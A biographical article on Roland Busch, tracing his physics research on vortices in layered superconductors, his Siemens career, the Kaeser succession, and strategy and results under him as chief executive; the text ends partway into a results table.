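# Roland Busch: physicist, Siemens manager and chief executive since 2021

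## From superconductivity research to head of strategy, 1990s to 2011

Roland Busch (born in Erlangen on 22 November 1964) is a German physicist and business executive. He joined Siemens in 1994 and has been its president and chief executive since February 2021. Siemens, a stock corporation based in Munich, makes equipment and software for industry and public infrastructure. Its Digital Industries business sells factory automation and software for designing products and plants. Smart Infrastructure supplies electrical and control technology for buildings and power grids, and Mobility builds trains and signalling. Siemens also holds shares in Siemens Healthineers, a separately listed medical-technology company.

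German law requires a stock corporation to have two boards. The Managing Board (Vorstand), made up of full-time executives including the chief executive, runs the company. The Supervisory Board (Aufsichtsrat) appoints those executives for up to five years at a time and oversees their work. In a company as large as Siemens, shareholders and employees each fill half of the Supervisory Board's seats. Nobody may sit on both boards of the same company, so a German chief executive, unlike many American ones, cannot chair the board that supervises him. The Supervisory Board had to approve every step in Busch's career from 2011 on.

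Siemens's fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is numbered by the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2005, for example, began in October 2004.

### Physics in Erlangen and Grenoble

Busch studied physics at the Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU), whose University Council he later chaired, and at the University of Grenoble. In a 2021 FAU interview, *Once a quantum theorist, now the CEO of Siemens*, he recalled writing his diploma thesis with Professor Frieder Lenz on quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks into protons and neutrons. That thesis is the only basis for the headline's "quantum theorist". For his doctorate he wanted a more applied subject and chose high-temperature superconductivity, under Professor Saemann-Ischenko.

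A superconductor loses its electrical resistance below a critical temperature. In some "high-temperature" compounds, that temperature is around 90 kelvin (about −183 °C), which is high enough to cool them with liquid nitrogen. Busch's dissertation, *Dissipative Prozesse im Mischzustand von Hoch-Tc-Supraleitern*, concerns how such materials still lose energy once a magnetic field has entered them.

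He found a second supervisor at Siemens, the physicist Günter Ries, who, by Busch's account, helped invent the MRI scanner. Busch told FAU that research with such everyday uses kept him motivated for three years and led him to join Siemens. His thesis is dated 1993, while the university dates the completed doctorate to 1994. Both dates can be right because a German university examines a thesis before conferring the degree, so 1994 is the better date for the doctorate.

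### The 1992 experiment

While still a doctoral student, Busch was first author of a paper in *Physical Review Letters*, "New aspects of the mixed state from 6-terminal measurements on Bi2Sr2CaCu2Ox single crystals" (1992), written with Ries, Werthner, Kreiselmeyer and Saemann-Ischenko. The material consists of copper-oxide sheets that conduct well, separated by nearly insulating layers. Measurements in *Conductivity Anisotropy in High Tc Superconductors* (1988) had shown that above the critical temperature it conducts about 100,000 times better along the sheets than across them.

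A magnetic field enters such a crystal as vortices, thin tubes of magnetic flux with electric current circling around them. In a strongly layered material, each tube is a stack of flat discs, one in each sheet. The physicist John Clem named the discs pancakes because, as he explains in *Pancake vortices*, the current circling in a disc's own sheet is about a hundred times that in any other sheet. An external current flowing through the crystal pushes the vortices sideways, and their motion produces a voltage, so the superconductor has resistance again. Physicists did not know whether the discs in a stack moved together, like a stiff rod, or slid past each other.

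Busch's group used contacts on both faces of the crystal to test whether the vortices moved as stiff rods or loose discs. They fed current in and out through the top face only, then measured the voltage along the top and the bottom. Stiff rods would drag their lower ends along at the same speed, so the two voltages would match. Loose discs would move near the current and hardly at all on the far side. The voltages did not match, so the vortices were not moving as rods. The group therefore treated the crystal as an ordinary conductor with very different resistivities along and across its sheets, and could calculate both from the two voltages. In a parallel experiment, reported in *Observation of two-dimensional vortices in Bi2Sr2CaCu2Ox*, Safar, Rodriguez and colleagues also found vortices that were "effectively two dimensional" over a wide range of conditions.

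A lopsided resistivity alone is enough to open a wide gap between the two voltages, as a short calculation shows. Wang, Wowchik and colleagues (2025), in *Generic Chiral Anomaly and Planar Hall Effect in a Non-Weyl System*, give formulas for the top and bottom voltages in a six-contact arrangement. Dividing one by the other gives

V(top) / V(bottom) = ln tan(π/4 + πl/2L) · sinh(πdα/L) / (2 sin(πl/L)),

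where L is the distance between the current contacts, d the thickness of the crystal, l the distance between the voltage contacts (one of them midway along the crystal) and α the square root of the ratio of the two resistivities. Take an invented crystal with L = 1 millimetre, d = 20 micrometres and l = 0.3 millimetres. For the resistivity ratio take 10,000, the typical value in *Shear-induced vortex decoupling in Bi2Sr2CaCu2O8 crystals*. Then α is 100 and the top voltage is about 186 times the bottom one. With equal resistivities the two voltages would be almost the same. Because the hyperbolic sine grows exponentially, a crystal twice as thick would push the ratio to about 100,000. The current simply does not get down there: Pethes, Pallinger and colleagues (2002), in *Potential and current distribution in strongly anisotropic Bi2Sr2CaCu2O8 single crystals*, estimated, citing Busch's paper,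 that current between contacts a millimetre apart reaches a depth of only about one micrometre.

### How the result held up

Busch's analysis assumed that conduction is "local", meaning that the current at any point depends only on the electric field at that point. Vortices could break this rule, because if a disc in one sheet pulls on its neighbours, a field in one place drives motion in another. Six contacts are a weak test of the assumption because they give two voltages, just enough to calculate the two unknown resistivities, with no extra measurement to check the result.

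Keener, Trawick and colleagues (1997), in *Nonlocal conductivity in Bi2Sr2CaCu2O8+δ crystals*, used eight. At Ohio State University, they sent current both along the sheets and across them, in magnetic fields of up to 0.3 tesla. If conduction were local, both arrangements should have given the same ratio of resistivities. The ratios differed, even where voltage was strictly proportional to current, and the group attributed the difference to coupling between vortices in different sheets.

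This did not bring back the stiff rods. Phillipson, Moore and Blum, in *A study of nonlocal conductivity in high-temperature superconductors*, point out that the Ohio group never saw the voltages become equal in both arrangements at once, as rods would require. They also suspect that the clash with Busch's local reading may come from approximations in his analysis, and that a fuller treatment of the same kind of data might remove it. Later evidence leans somewhat in Busch's favour. Pallinger, Sas and colleagues, in *Bardeen-Stephen flux flow law disobeyed in the high-Tc superconductor Bi2Sr2CaCu2O8+δ*, went back to his published curves and compared the resistivity he had derived for the direction across the sheets with another group's separate measurement of it. The two agreed well, and Pallinger and colleagues thought it unlikely that nonlocal effects had spoiled his figures. (They then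 used the figures against a standard theory: resistance along the sheets rose as the three-quarter power of the magnetic field, where the theory predicts a straight proportion.)

A finding published in 1998 was more awkward for Busch and others in the field. Physicists had generally assumed that current spreads evenly across the width of such a crystal. Fuchs, Zeldov and colleagues tested this in *Where does the transport current flow in Bi2Sr2CaCu2O8 crystals?* by placing a row of seven tiny magnetic sensors under a crystal and mapping the field the current produced. In an applied field of 0.1 tesla, the current was even at 83 kelvin, but half of it ran along the edges at 70 kelvin and practically all of it did at 55 kelvin. Vortices must cross a barrier at the surface to enter or leave the crystal. Most of the force is needed there, so the current concentrates at the edges. The measured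 resistance therefore belongs largely to the edges and can be orders of magnitude lower than that of the interior. Fuchs and colleagues cite the 1992 paper among the works from which physicists had usually drawn conclusions about the interior.

Fuchs, Doyle and colleagues at the same laboratory later reported a test of edge effects in *Transport properties of Bi2Sr2CaCu2O8 crystals with and without surface barriers*. They measured the resistance of large square crystals with contacts far from any edge, then cut the crystals into narrow strips and measured again. Cutting roughly tripled the resistance above the critical temperature, where a narrower conductor should have more, but lowered it by up to a factor of 100 below that temperature. The energy that vortices seemed to need to move was higher in the strips than in the squares, and the strip values were comparable to published ones, including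 Busch's. This suggests that some of his values describe the edges of the crystals rather than the bulk, at least in weak magnetic fields. The effect fades near the critical temperature and at about 2 tesla.

The picture of loosely coupled discs and the method have therefore both lasted better than the exact values. In *Length-scale-dependent phase transition in Bi2Sr2CaCu2O8 single crystals*, Vad, Mészáros and colleagues used Busch's analysis to obtain the resistivities of their own samples. The 2025 work of Wang and colleagues in Cologne applies the six-contact technique to a different material, zirconium pentatelluride, and cites the 1992 paper as one of two references for the method.

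### Planning, consulting and car electronics

Busch spent about a year in industrial research. *Dr. Roland Busch* (2017), an official Siemens CV, lists his first post as project head in the Corporate Research and Development Department in Erlangen in 1994. The FAU interview confirms that he started in research and, in general terms, that he later worked on strategy. The evidence for his posts from 1995 to 2007 comes from the company's own CVs, which give titles and places but no results, so what he achieved in them must largely be inferred.

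In 1995 he moved to the Automotive Systems Group in Regensburg, which made electronics for cars. He worked in strategic planning there as an expert on fuel cells, which generate electricity from hydrogen. Carmakers were then considering them as a replacement for the combustion engine. From 1997 he was also assistant to the group's executive management. In 1998 he became head of Central Quality and Internal Consulting in the Process and Information Management unit. Judging by the title, he probably worked on quality standards and advised other parts of Siemens on how they were organised.

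Busch returned to the car business in 2001, when Siemens merged its automotive electronics business with VDO, a maker of dashboard instruments that had belonged to the Mannesmann group. He worked on the integration of the new company, Siemens VDO Automotive AG, as head of strategy and consulting. A year later he took charge of the Infotainment Solutions Division, which Siemens' *CV* (2024) places within Siemens VDO. Infotainment covers a car's radio, navigation and display systems. The division was the first product business he had run, after seven years of planning and advising.

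Siemens VDO was a large supplier. According to the motoring news site The Auto Channel (2006), it sold infotainment directly to carmakers, along with products for petrol and diesel engines, safety and chassis systems and body electronics. Sales in fiscal 2005 came to €9.6 billion. *Germany VDO Automotive on target but Siemens bosses want more*, published by the trade publication Just Auto, reported that sales rose by 6.7% and operating profit by 12%. Operating profit was roughly €630 million, a margin of 6.6%, which was above Siemens's target of 5% to 6% for the unit. These figures cover all of Siemens VDO, so they are a poor measure of infotainment alone. Busch also left the division during 2005.

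### Shanghai, trains and corporate strategy

In 2005 Busch went to Shanghai as president and chief executive of Siemens VDO Automotive Asia Pacific. Wolfgang Dehen, the head of Siemens VDO, had earlier told a German newspaper that he aimed to triple sales in Asia within five years, Just Auto reported, citing Reuters. Sales there were about $758 million in 2002/03, so tripling them meant reaching about $2.3 billion. Dehen reckoned that this required growing at least as fast as the Asian market. The target doesn't measure Busch's own results, and he arrived partway through the five years and left before they ended.

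Siemens as a whole was expanding in China at the time. *Siemens Outlines Plan for China* (2005), a company announcement carried by the telecoms news site Light Reading, reported Chinese sales of €3.8 billion for fiscal 2004, up 15% on the year before, and new orders of €4.2 billion, up 20%. Sales grew by 28% in local currency, and much of the difference came from the euro's rise. The automotive company in Shanghai was one part of this business. The announcement also named Richard Hausmann as the new chief executive of Siemens Ltd., China, a separate company.

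Busch returned to Erlangen in 2007 to head Siemens's urban rail business, the Mass Transit Division of the Transportation Systems Group. Siemens sold VDO to the German supplier Continental the same year. In 2008 he moved to the Corporate Development Department in Munich as head of Corporate Strategies. This was his third strategy post, after Regensburg and the VDO merger, and the first that covered the entire company. He held it until 2011, when he joined the Managing Board.

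## Ten years on the Managing Board and the succession to Joe Kaeser, 2011 to 2021

Busch joined the Managing Board on 1 April 2011. Six months later he took charge of Infrastructure and Cities, a new sector with about 87,000 employees. Until then, the chief executive, Peter Löscher, had run Siemens as three sectors: Industry, Energy and Healthcare.

### A sector for cities

Löscher looked to cities for growth. In a notice to the stock exchange, Siemens (2011) said it aimed to take a leading part in developing and renewing cities in industrial and emerging countries. The company estimated the urban investment it could compete for at about €300 billion a year, as the trade magazine GIT Sicherheit reported in *Siemens* (2011).

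Trains, traffic systems and building technology came from the Industry sector. Power distribution and smart grids, which use sensors and software to balance supply and demand, came from the Energy sector. Siemens also appointed city account managers so that a mayor could discuss trams, street lights and substations with one person.

Selling to cities in this way brought in only a small part of the sector's business. By fiscal 2013 the account managers covered 69 cities, with orders of €1.9 billion, up 11% on the year before. This was about 9% of the sector's total orders of €21.9 billion. A single contract for commuter trains on London's Thameslink route was worth €3.0 billion.

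### Two profit margins for fiscal 2013

In December 2013 Busch presented his sector's results to investors in London. The slides, *Siemens Infrastructure & Cities Sector* (2013), list revenue of €17.9 billion and about 89,500 employees. The sector reported a profit of about €0.3 billion, a margin of 1.6%. Without what Busch called one-time charges, its "underlying" profit was about €1.2 billion, or 6.7%. The charges were €0.5 billion for restructuring, €0.3 billion for troubled projects and €0.1 billion related to Invensys Rail, a British signalling business that Siemens had bought that year.

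Neither margin is a good guide to a normal year. Most of the restructuring money paid for cutting about 5,000 jobs, some 1,400 of them in Germany. In *Financial Performance and Priorities*, the sector's finance chief, Hannes Apitzsch (2013), expected the savings to cover this cost by fiscal 2015, so it is reasonable to exclude it. The project charges are harder to exclude, because about 40% of the sector's business consisted of large made-to-order systems such as trains and control centres, for which delays are an ordinary risk. Excluding the other items but keeping the project charges gives a margin of about 5%.

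The trend was no better. The table combines figures from Busch and Apitzsch. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The fiscal 2011 figures cover the same businesses before the sector began operating.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | EBITDA margin, reported | EBITDA margin, underlying | Free cash flow | Free cash flow, transport only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | €17.0bn | 8.3% | 8.7% | €1.2bn | €0.6bn |
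| 2012 | €17.6bn | 7.5% | 8.2% | €0.7bn | −€0.1bn |
| 2013 | €17.9bn | 3.7% | 8.2% | €0.4bn | −€0.6bn |

Even on the more favourable measure, profitability slipped in Busch's first two years and stayed near the bottom of the target range of 8% to 12%. The cash figures point to trouble in transport, which went from generating €0.6 billion to using €0.6 billion, while buildings and power grids together improved from €0.6 billion to €0.9 billion. Apitzsch explained that late projects held up customers' payments, that very large orders required bigger stocks of parts, and that customers across the industry were paying less in advance.

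### The late high-speed trains

The damage was clearest in the second quarter of fiscal 2013, from January to March. The sector's earnings fell to €27 million from €270 million a year earlier, and high-speed train projects accounted for €161 million of the drop, or about two-thirds, according to Computer & Automation's *Siemens, order intake and sales per business*.

Two orders for versions of the Velaro, Siemens's high-speed train, were running late. Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, had ordered one version to run as ICEs, and Eurostar had ordered another. The €161 million is a total for high-speed trains, so it should not all be attributed to the Deutsche Bahn order. An international train must work with the power supply and safety equipment of every country it enters, and the authorities must approve it for service, a process called homologation. The Deutsche Bahn version carried separate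 train-control systems for Germany, France and Belgium, as well as one for the newer European standard.

Jochen Eickholt, who ran the Rail Systems division under Busch, blamed the problems partly on the authorities. In *On track to target achievement* (2013), he also listed project complexity, weak management of product development and suppliers, and "people". Siemens had replaced half the managers on the division's top two levels. It had also agreed to freeze requirements during approval and to hold monthly meetings with the customer and the assessor.

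Deutsche Bahn received its first trains in November 2013, for training and tests. The trains were then approved for passenger service in Germany, including with two coupled together. Siemens then delivered two more and promised another four for spring 2014, according to Innovations Report's *ICE trains for Deutsche Bahn approved for Germany*. Busch told investors that the Eurostar trains would enter service in 2015 and that the timeline was "still challenging".

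He called both orders "legacy projects", and the dates support that description. Deutsche Bahn ordered its trains in 2008, when Busch was moving from urban rail to corporate strategy, and Siemens booked the €0.8 billion Eurostar order in fiscal 2011, before his sector began work. He did not choose the contracts or their deadlines, but he was in charge of carrying them out from October 2011, well over a year before the quarter with the €161 million charge.

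Busch's own decisions are easier to see in the orders he took or refused. The sector turned down projects worth more than €5 billion in fiscal 2013. His main example was a contract worth over £2 billion to supply trains for Crossrail, the new line under London, and maintain them for 32 years. Siemens lacked the capacity, could not reuse an existing design and thought the timetable was too tight. It took a smaller order for Crossrail's signalling and communications instead.

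The sector accepted the Thameslink order, whose trains would cross no borders and be simpler to approve. It also accepted a €1.6 billion order for driverless metro lines in Riyadh, on condition that Siemens did none of the civil engineering. Apitzsch added an "early warning system" for projects in difficulty and had people from outside the projects review more than 30% of the order backlog. Siemens's own rail-automation business would supply the safety equipment for Deutsche Bahn's next generation of intercity trains. Outside suppliers had provided it for the Velaros.

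These were sensible responses to the failures Eickholt described. By December 2013 it was too early to tell whether they had worked, because he estimated that a typical rail project took two to four years.

### The end of the sector and the duties that followed

Siemens removed Löscher in the summer of 2013 after a series of profit warnings and promoted its finance chief, Joe Kaeser, to replace him. *Manager Magazin* soon reported that Kaeser would dismantle Infrastructure and Cities. But Kaeser told employees that changing its structure was "not a priority", as Sheahan reported in *Siemens infrastructure unit revamp not a priority* for Reuters. He also said that Siemens would not give up businesses simply because they were performing badly.

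In May 2014 Kaeser nevertheless announced Vision 2020, a reorganisation that replaced all the sectors with nine divisions from 1 October. Infrastructure and Cities was dissolved after exactly three years, at the end of the year in which Busch had promised to bring its margin back into the target range.

Busch kept his place on the Managing Board, probably for several reasons. Kaeser had removed a whole layer of management rather than singling out one sector for its performance, and the divisions still needed board members to oversee them. The train contracts had been signed before Busch took charge, and his other businesses were doing better. His seat was not guaranteed, though. Michael Süß, who had joined the board on the same day and ran the Energy sector, left in May 2014.

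After the reorganisation, Busch oversaw much of what he had run before. An undated biography from Green Talents, a German government competition for young researchers, lists his responsibilities as the Energy Management, Building Technologies and Mobility divisions, the Asia and Australia region, sustainability and sales.

Siemens's official CV groups Busch's later posts under 2011, so announcements from the time are a better guide to when he held them. When Siemens announced board changes on 18 September 2019, he was already chief operating officer and chief technology officer (Siemens, 2019). He was also responsible for corporate development, Siemens Mobility and next47, a unit that invests in start-ups. Siemens had set up next47 in 2016 with €1 billion to spend over five years and named it after 1847, the year the company was founded.

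On 1 December 2019 Busch also became labour director, the board member legally responsible for personnel in large German companies. He took over from Janina Kugel, whose contract was about to expire, and probably held the post for ten months, until Judith Wiese joined the board as head of human resources.

As technology chief he was responsible for research and development, on which Siemens spent €4.6 billion in fiscal 2020, about a third more than in 2013. He was also chief sustainability officer. Siemens had pledged in 2015 to make its own operations carbon neutral by 2030, and by early 2021 it reported that its emissions had fallen by more than 54% since 2014. Siemens' *Leadership succession successfully completed* gives both the spending and emissions figures but credits Kaeser and Busch together, so they don't show how much was due to Busch.

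His largest project in these years failed. In September 2017 Siemens agreed to merge its train business with Alstom, the French maker of the TGV, and to hold slightly more than half of the combined company. Busch was to chair its board of directors, and Alstom's chief executive, Henri Poupart-Lafarge, would run it. The two companies argued that Europe needed a manufacturer large enough to compete with the Chinese state company CRRC.

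The European Commission prohibited the merger on 6 February 2019. It found that the deal would reduce competition in signalling and very-high-speed trains, and that selling the businesses the two companies had offered to give up would not be enough to prevent this. Siemens kept Mobility, and Busch stayed responsible for it.

### Vision 2020+ and the separation of Siemens Energy

In 2018 Kaeser followed Vision 2020 with Vision 2020+, which gave the businesses more independence from head office. He compared Siemens to a fleet of ships, each moving under its own power, and denied that he was breaking it up, according to Reuters' *Siemens CEO says breakup is not the goal*. Within about two and a half years, Siemens had become three listed companies.

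The case for splitting rests largely on the "conglomerate discount", which means that investors often value a company with many unrelated businesses at less than those businesses would be worth separately. Someone who wants shares in a medical scanner business may not want to own a wind turbine business as well. Kaeser also thought that breadth made companies slow.

In the energy business, world demand for large gas turbines had collapsed, and price competition with General Electric and Mitsubishi was fierce. Siemens moved about 80,000 employees into a new company, Siemens Energy, and listed it on the stock exchange on 28 September 2020. Siemens gave 55% of the shares to its own shareholders and kept about 35%, and its pension trust held the rest.

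From October 2019, Busch was responsible for carrying out Vision 2020+, although Kaeser took personal charge of the energy side the following spring.

Both sides of the argument can cite Siemens Energy's later history. Its market value rose from about €16 billion at the listing to €24 billion by January 2021. In 2023 faults in its wind turbines cost it billions, and banks hesitated to lend to it. Then AI data centres needed electricity, orders for gas turbines surged, and the share price rose more than twentyfold in three years.

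In August 2026 Tobias Bäumler, chairman of the central works council, the elected body that represents Siemens employees, called the separation of Siemens Energy and Siemens Healthineers from the company a mistake. He told the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* that both had developed superbly and that Siemens would be worth even more with them. Unternehmen-Heute's *Siemens-Betriebsrat kritisiert Kaeser-Umbau* reports that he thought profit margins alone had driven the split and that the Kaeser era had fostered closed-off departments. He praised Busch, under whom he saw a turn towards technology.

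Kaeser has almost the opposite regret. In a 2026 documentary for the German broadcaster ZDF, he complained that Siemens had not separated from the businesses quickly or completely enough, and argued that keeping large stakes had hurt their valuation. A blog published the documentary in English translation as Ludditus' *Why Siemens is changing forever right now*. Kaeser was defending his record generally and did not mention Bäumler.

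Bäumler's point about value is stronger for the company than for its owners. Siemens shareholders received most of Siemens Energy directly, and those who kept the shares gained from the recovery. If Siemens had kept the business, it would also have had to bear the wind losses of 2023, and nobody can know how investors would then have valued the combined company. But employees received no shares in the spin-off merely by working there, and Bäumler said explicitly that he was judging it from their side. His contrast between the two chief executives is too simple, because Busch helped carry out Kaeser's plan.

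### From deputy to chief executive

The succession began with the board changes of September 2019. The Supervisory Board made Busch deputy chief executive from 1 October and assigned Michael Sen, another member of the Managing Board, to lead the future energy company. Revill and Hübner (2020) of Reuters later recalled that Sen had been one of the favourites to succeed Kaeser. The Supervisory Board's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, praised Sen's experience at the energy company E.ON and said that Busch's promotion underlined the importance of industrial digitalisation. Officially the succession was still open, and the Supervisory Board planned to settle it in summer 2020.

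It did so earlier, at an extraordinary meeting on 19 March 2020. Kaeser told the board that he would not seek another contract, and the board named Busch as his successor, with a new five-year contract from 1 April. On the same day, Siemens (2020) announced that Sen was leaving "by mutual agreement", along with Klaus Patzak, the energy company's designated finance chief. Christian Bruch, an executive from the industrial-gas company Linde, would replace Sen.

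Snabe said that Busch combined entrepreneurial foresight and closeness to customers with a deep understanding of Siemens's technologies. He gave no reason for the two departures. A source told Revill and Hübner of disagreement over how much of Siemens Energy the parent should keep, and others said Sen wanted the stake to be much smaller than Siemens planned.

If so, Sen's position was closer to the clean break that Kaeser later wished had happened. The press had expected Busch's promotion. The open questions were about the energy company, which had lost its two designated leaders six months before its listing.

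Busch took over in stages. From 1 April 2020 he was responsible for bringing together Digital Industries, Smart Infrastructure and Mobility and for planning the fiscal 2021 budget. On 1 October he and his new management team took charge of the businesses that would remain in Siemens. Kaeser kept the title of chief executive until the annual shareholders' meeting on 3 February 2021 and went on to chair the Supervisory Board of Siemens Energy.

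At the handover Kaeser said that Siemens needed a leader with a profound grasp of digital technology and the ability to put plans into practice. Snabe praised Busch's "strategic wisdom and operating successes". Busch's background in physics and strategy and his years as technology chief are stronger evidence of strategic wisdom than his results at Infrastructure and Cities, his first large command, are of operating success. Its buildings and grid businesses improved under him, but its margin was 1.6% in one year.

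Busch took over a much smaller company than the one whose board he had joined. In fiscal 2019, including the energy business, Siemens reported revenue of €86.8 billion and about 385,000 employees. For fiscal 2020, after the energy spin-off, the figures were €57.1 billion and 293,000.

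## Siemens under Busch since February 2021

When Busch became chief executive, Siemens already made both industrial equipment and the software to design and run it, but largely in separate units. His strategy was to sell the two together, which he called combining "the real and the digital worlds". He wanted manufacturers that bought Siemens motors and controllers to also buy its software for designing products, simulating production lines and analysing machine data. Software subscriptions also bring in steadier income than equipment sales, because customers stop ordering equipment when they cut investment.

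### Xcelerator, Microsoft and Nvidia

In June 2022 Siemens launched Xcelerator, a digital business platform that includes an online marketplace for software, digital services and network-connected equipment. In *The Next Stage of Growth* (2026), his speech to the annual shareholders' meeting, Busch said that more than 24,000 customers used Siemens software by subscription over the internet. Seven in ten were new customers, and nearly nine in ten were small or medium-sized firms. Small firms may spend little, so recurring revenue is a better measure of success than the number of customers. Recurring revenue in the software business of Digital Industries grew by an average of 13% a year to €5.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to *Siemens enters next stage of growth with its ONE Tech Company program* (2025), Busch's main speech on strategy to investors.

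In October 2023 Siemens and Microsoft introduced the Industrial Copilot, an AI assistant for engineers. An engineer describes in ordinary language what a machine should do, and the assistant drafts the code for its controller. Busch credits it with productivity gains of "up to 30%", a best case that gives little idea of the usual gain. A later product, the Eigen Engineering Agent, carries out engineering tasks itself. Busch and Siemens finance chief Veronika Bienert said in *Record third quarter* (2026) that hundreds of customers in more than 30 countries had signed up for it by August 2026.

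In January 2026 Busch and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, announced plans for an "industrial AI operating system", their name for several joint projects, according to Bloomberg's *Siemens CEO Busch Eyes M&A in AI, Life Sciences, Software* (2026). The companies plan to use Nvidia's technology to make Siemens's chip-design software up to ten times faster, and they are designing data centres together. They also want to build factories run by AI, starting with Siemens's plant in Erlangen.

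Siemens plans to invest more than €1 billion in AI over three years. That is about 5% of what it would spend on research and development in that time at its fiscal 2025 rate of €6.6 billion a year.

### AI in a PepsiCo factory

Industrial AI is AI used to design, control and maintain machines, factories, buildings, grids and trains. Busch's main factory example is PepsiCo, the first customer for Siemens's Digital Twin Composer. A digital twin is a computer model of a real object, such as a production line, that can be updated with data from the original. Busch told shareholders that one PepsiCo factory had become 20% more efficient in three months. He did not define efficiency or compare the factory with a similar one that had no twin, so it is uncertain how much of the gain came from the software.

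If bottles keep piling up in front of the labelling machine in such a factory, engineers can use AI to try thousands of combinations of conveyor speeds in the digital twin. They then change the real line only when they have found one that works.

Many AI models, including the language models behind chatbots, choose their output partly at random, so the same input can produce different results. This does no harm in the twin, because engineers can test ten suggestions and throw away nine. On the production line, a controller reads its sensors and adjusts valves and motors many times a second. If the same reading opened a filling valve for half a second on one bottle and for longer on the next, some bottles would overflow. Engineers would also struggle to reproduce the fault, and a machine that passed a safety test would no longer be guaranteed to behave the same way next time.

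Busch and Bienert acknowledged that customers' AI trials "usually get stuck in the testing phase" and offered another new product, Intelligence Center X, as the remedy. It monitors the quality of AI models, limits what AI agents may do and leaves critical decisions to people. These controls should reduce the risk, but Busch also says the Digital Twin Composer can control machines directly. Without a person or a fixed program to check each command, variable output becomes dangerous again.

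### Buying software and selling motors

Busch's two largest purchases, both completed in 2025, were American software companies. Altair, which cost about $10 billion, makes software that can simulate how a part will bend or heat up before anyone builds it. Dotmatics, which cost $5.1 billion, makes software that scientists, particularly in drug research, use to collect and analyse laboratory data. Siemens already sold equipment and software for making medicines, and Dotmatics added software for the research stage.

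It is too early to tell whether the two acquisitions were worth the price. Integration costs took 0.7 percentage points off Digital Industries' profit margin between April and June 2026, though it still reached 18.7%. Busch and Bienert reported "early revenue synergies", meaning extra sales from selling the products together, but gave no figure.

Siemens also sold Innomotics, a maker of large electric motors and drives, to the American investment firm KPS Capital Partners for €3.5 billion. Innomotics had about 15,000 employees and more than €3 billion in annual revenue, according to *Siemens enters next stage of growth with its ONE Tech Company program*, a Siemens announcement republished by the trade site EMR. Siemens later confirmed that the sale closed at the start of fiscal 2025 and produced an after-tax gain of €2.1 billion.

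### Russia and the job cuts in automation

Siemens announced in May 2022 that it would leave Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine. It had done business there for about 170 years and employed about 3,000 people. The company booked €0.6 billion in charges for the quarter from January to March, mostly in its train business.

In March 2025 Siemens said it would cut about 5,600 jobs in its automation business by the end of fiscal 2027, around 2,600 of them in Germany. It also planned to cut 450 jobs in its electric vehicle charging business. The company blamed weak demand, especially in China and Germany, and stronger competition. An agreement with employee representatives rules out compulsory redundancies in Germany.

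Demand has since improved. Automation orders rose by 11% between April and June 2026, and Digital Industries' orders in China rose by 17%. That weakens one of the company's two reasons, although many European factories still had spare capacity. The other reason, competition, is real. To keep up in China, Siemens now develops cheaper products there, and their sales have been growing by about 25%.

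### ONE Tech Company

In early 2025 Busch presented ONE Tech Company, a programme to make the Siemens businesses share technology, data and sales systems. It reverses part of Vision 2020+, which had given the businesses more independence. Busch had helped to carry out Vision 2020+.

The businesses had built up their own systems over decades. Siemens has about 30,000 software engineers, who used roughly 900 versions of development tools, and Busch wants to reduce these to a few dozen. He also wants one system for finance and operations and one for customer data. Six sales organisations will remain, but with shared tools and one digital number for each customer. A salesperson should then be able to see, for example, that a factory buys Siemens controllers but no Siemens software.

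The heads of divisions and national companies lose authority under this plan. Siemens will merge functions such as law and human resources and develop more technology centrally, according to heise online's *Siemens to cut many "Chief" titles and close software subsidiary evosoft*, which cites the business newspaper *Handelsblatt*. Siemens has hundreds of chief executives, finance chiefs and other "chiefs" below group level, many of whom are to get "Head of" titles instead. Siemens did not comment. Busch and the Managing Board told the affected managers on 6 August 2026, according to *Bericht* (2026), a report on the German site FinanzNachrichten.

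On 1 October Siemens also combined four automation units into one under Rainer Brehm, as Knoll (2026) had reported in August in *Siemens' Automation Business*. The Managing Board has shrunk from seven members to five, according to Business Chief's *How Key Leadership Changes Drive Strategy at Siemens*. One of the five, Peter Koerte, is now responsible for technology, strategy and Smart Infrastructure. *Handelsblatt* reported that Siemens might dissolve the Digital Industries and Smart Infrastructure divisions in 2027.

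*Siemens gegen Siemens*, a July 2026 analysis in Austria's *Industriemagazin*, argued that the programme could change how investors value the company if Busch overcomes internal resistance. *Handelsblatt* found nervousness among staff, and one insider thought that many still underestimated the effects.

The IG Metall trade union supports the plan. Jürgen Kerner, deputy chairman of both the union and the Siemens Supervisory Board, said it offered Siemens the best long-term prospects. The union may still find some of the company's decisions hard to accept, such as the closure of evosoft, a software subsidiary in Nuremberg with nearly 380 employees. Siemens cited a lack of orders, but this was largely its own choice, since it placed about 95% of evosoft's orders and intends to do more of the work itself, partly abroad. *Handelsblatt* reported that evosoft had made heavy losses for years and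 that the closure was not directly connected with ONE Tech Company.

### Giving up control of Healthineers

Siemens owns about 67% of Siemens Healthineers and plans to give roughly half of that stake to its own shareholders in April or May 2027. They will receive one Healthineers share for every two Siemens shares they hold, according to trend's *Siemens setzt sich nach Rekordjahr höhere Ziele* (2026).

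Siemens will keep just under 33% of Healthineers and wants to reduce that stake further over time. Once it no longer controls Healthineers, it will stop including the subsidiary's revenue in its own, which will fall by more than a quarter.

Busch argues that the two companies have less and less in common. Healthcare has its own growing body of regulation, he says, and the digital products Siemens sells to factories and building owners do not transfer well to hospitals. Healthineers should also appeal to more investors once more of its shares trade freely. He announced the plan in November 2025, but Siemens first needed binding decisions from the German tax authorities, which it had received by August 2026. Shareholders of both companies are due to vote in February 2027.

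The timing worries some investors. In November 2026, Healthineers issued a disappointing forecast for fiscal 2027, with China a particular problem. wallstreetONLINE's *Schwächelnde Zahlen* (2026) asked whether the spin-off was coming at the wrong moment. A low share price matters less in a spin-off than in a sale, because shareholders receive the shares and can wait for a recovery. It would matter more if Siemens sold its remaining third before the price improved.

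Employees may have a stronger objection. FinanzNachrichten reported that Tobias Bäumler, the works council chairman, counts the separation of Healthineers among Kaeser's mistakes. Kaeser listed the company on the stock exchange in 2018, but Busch is giving up control of it.

### Results from fiscal 2021 to 2026

The table gives the figures Siemens first published for each year. Those for fiscal 2024 and 2025 come from the results announcement by Siemens (2025), and those for 2026 come from a report in *trend*. Industrial Business profit is the combined profit of the operating industrial businesses, before group-level items.

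| Fiscal year | Revenue | Industrial Business profit | Margin | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €62.3bn | €8.8bn | 15.0% | €6.7bn |
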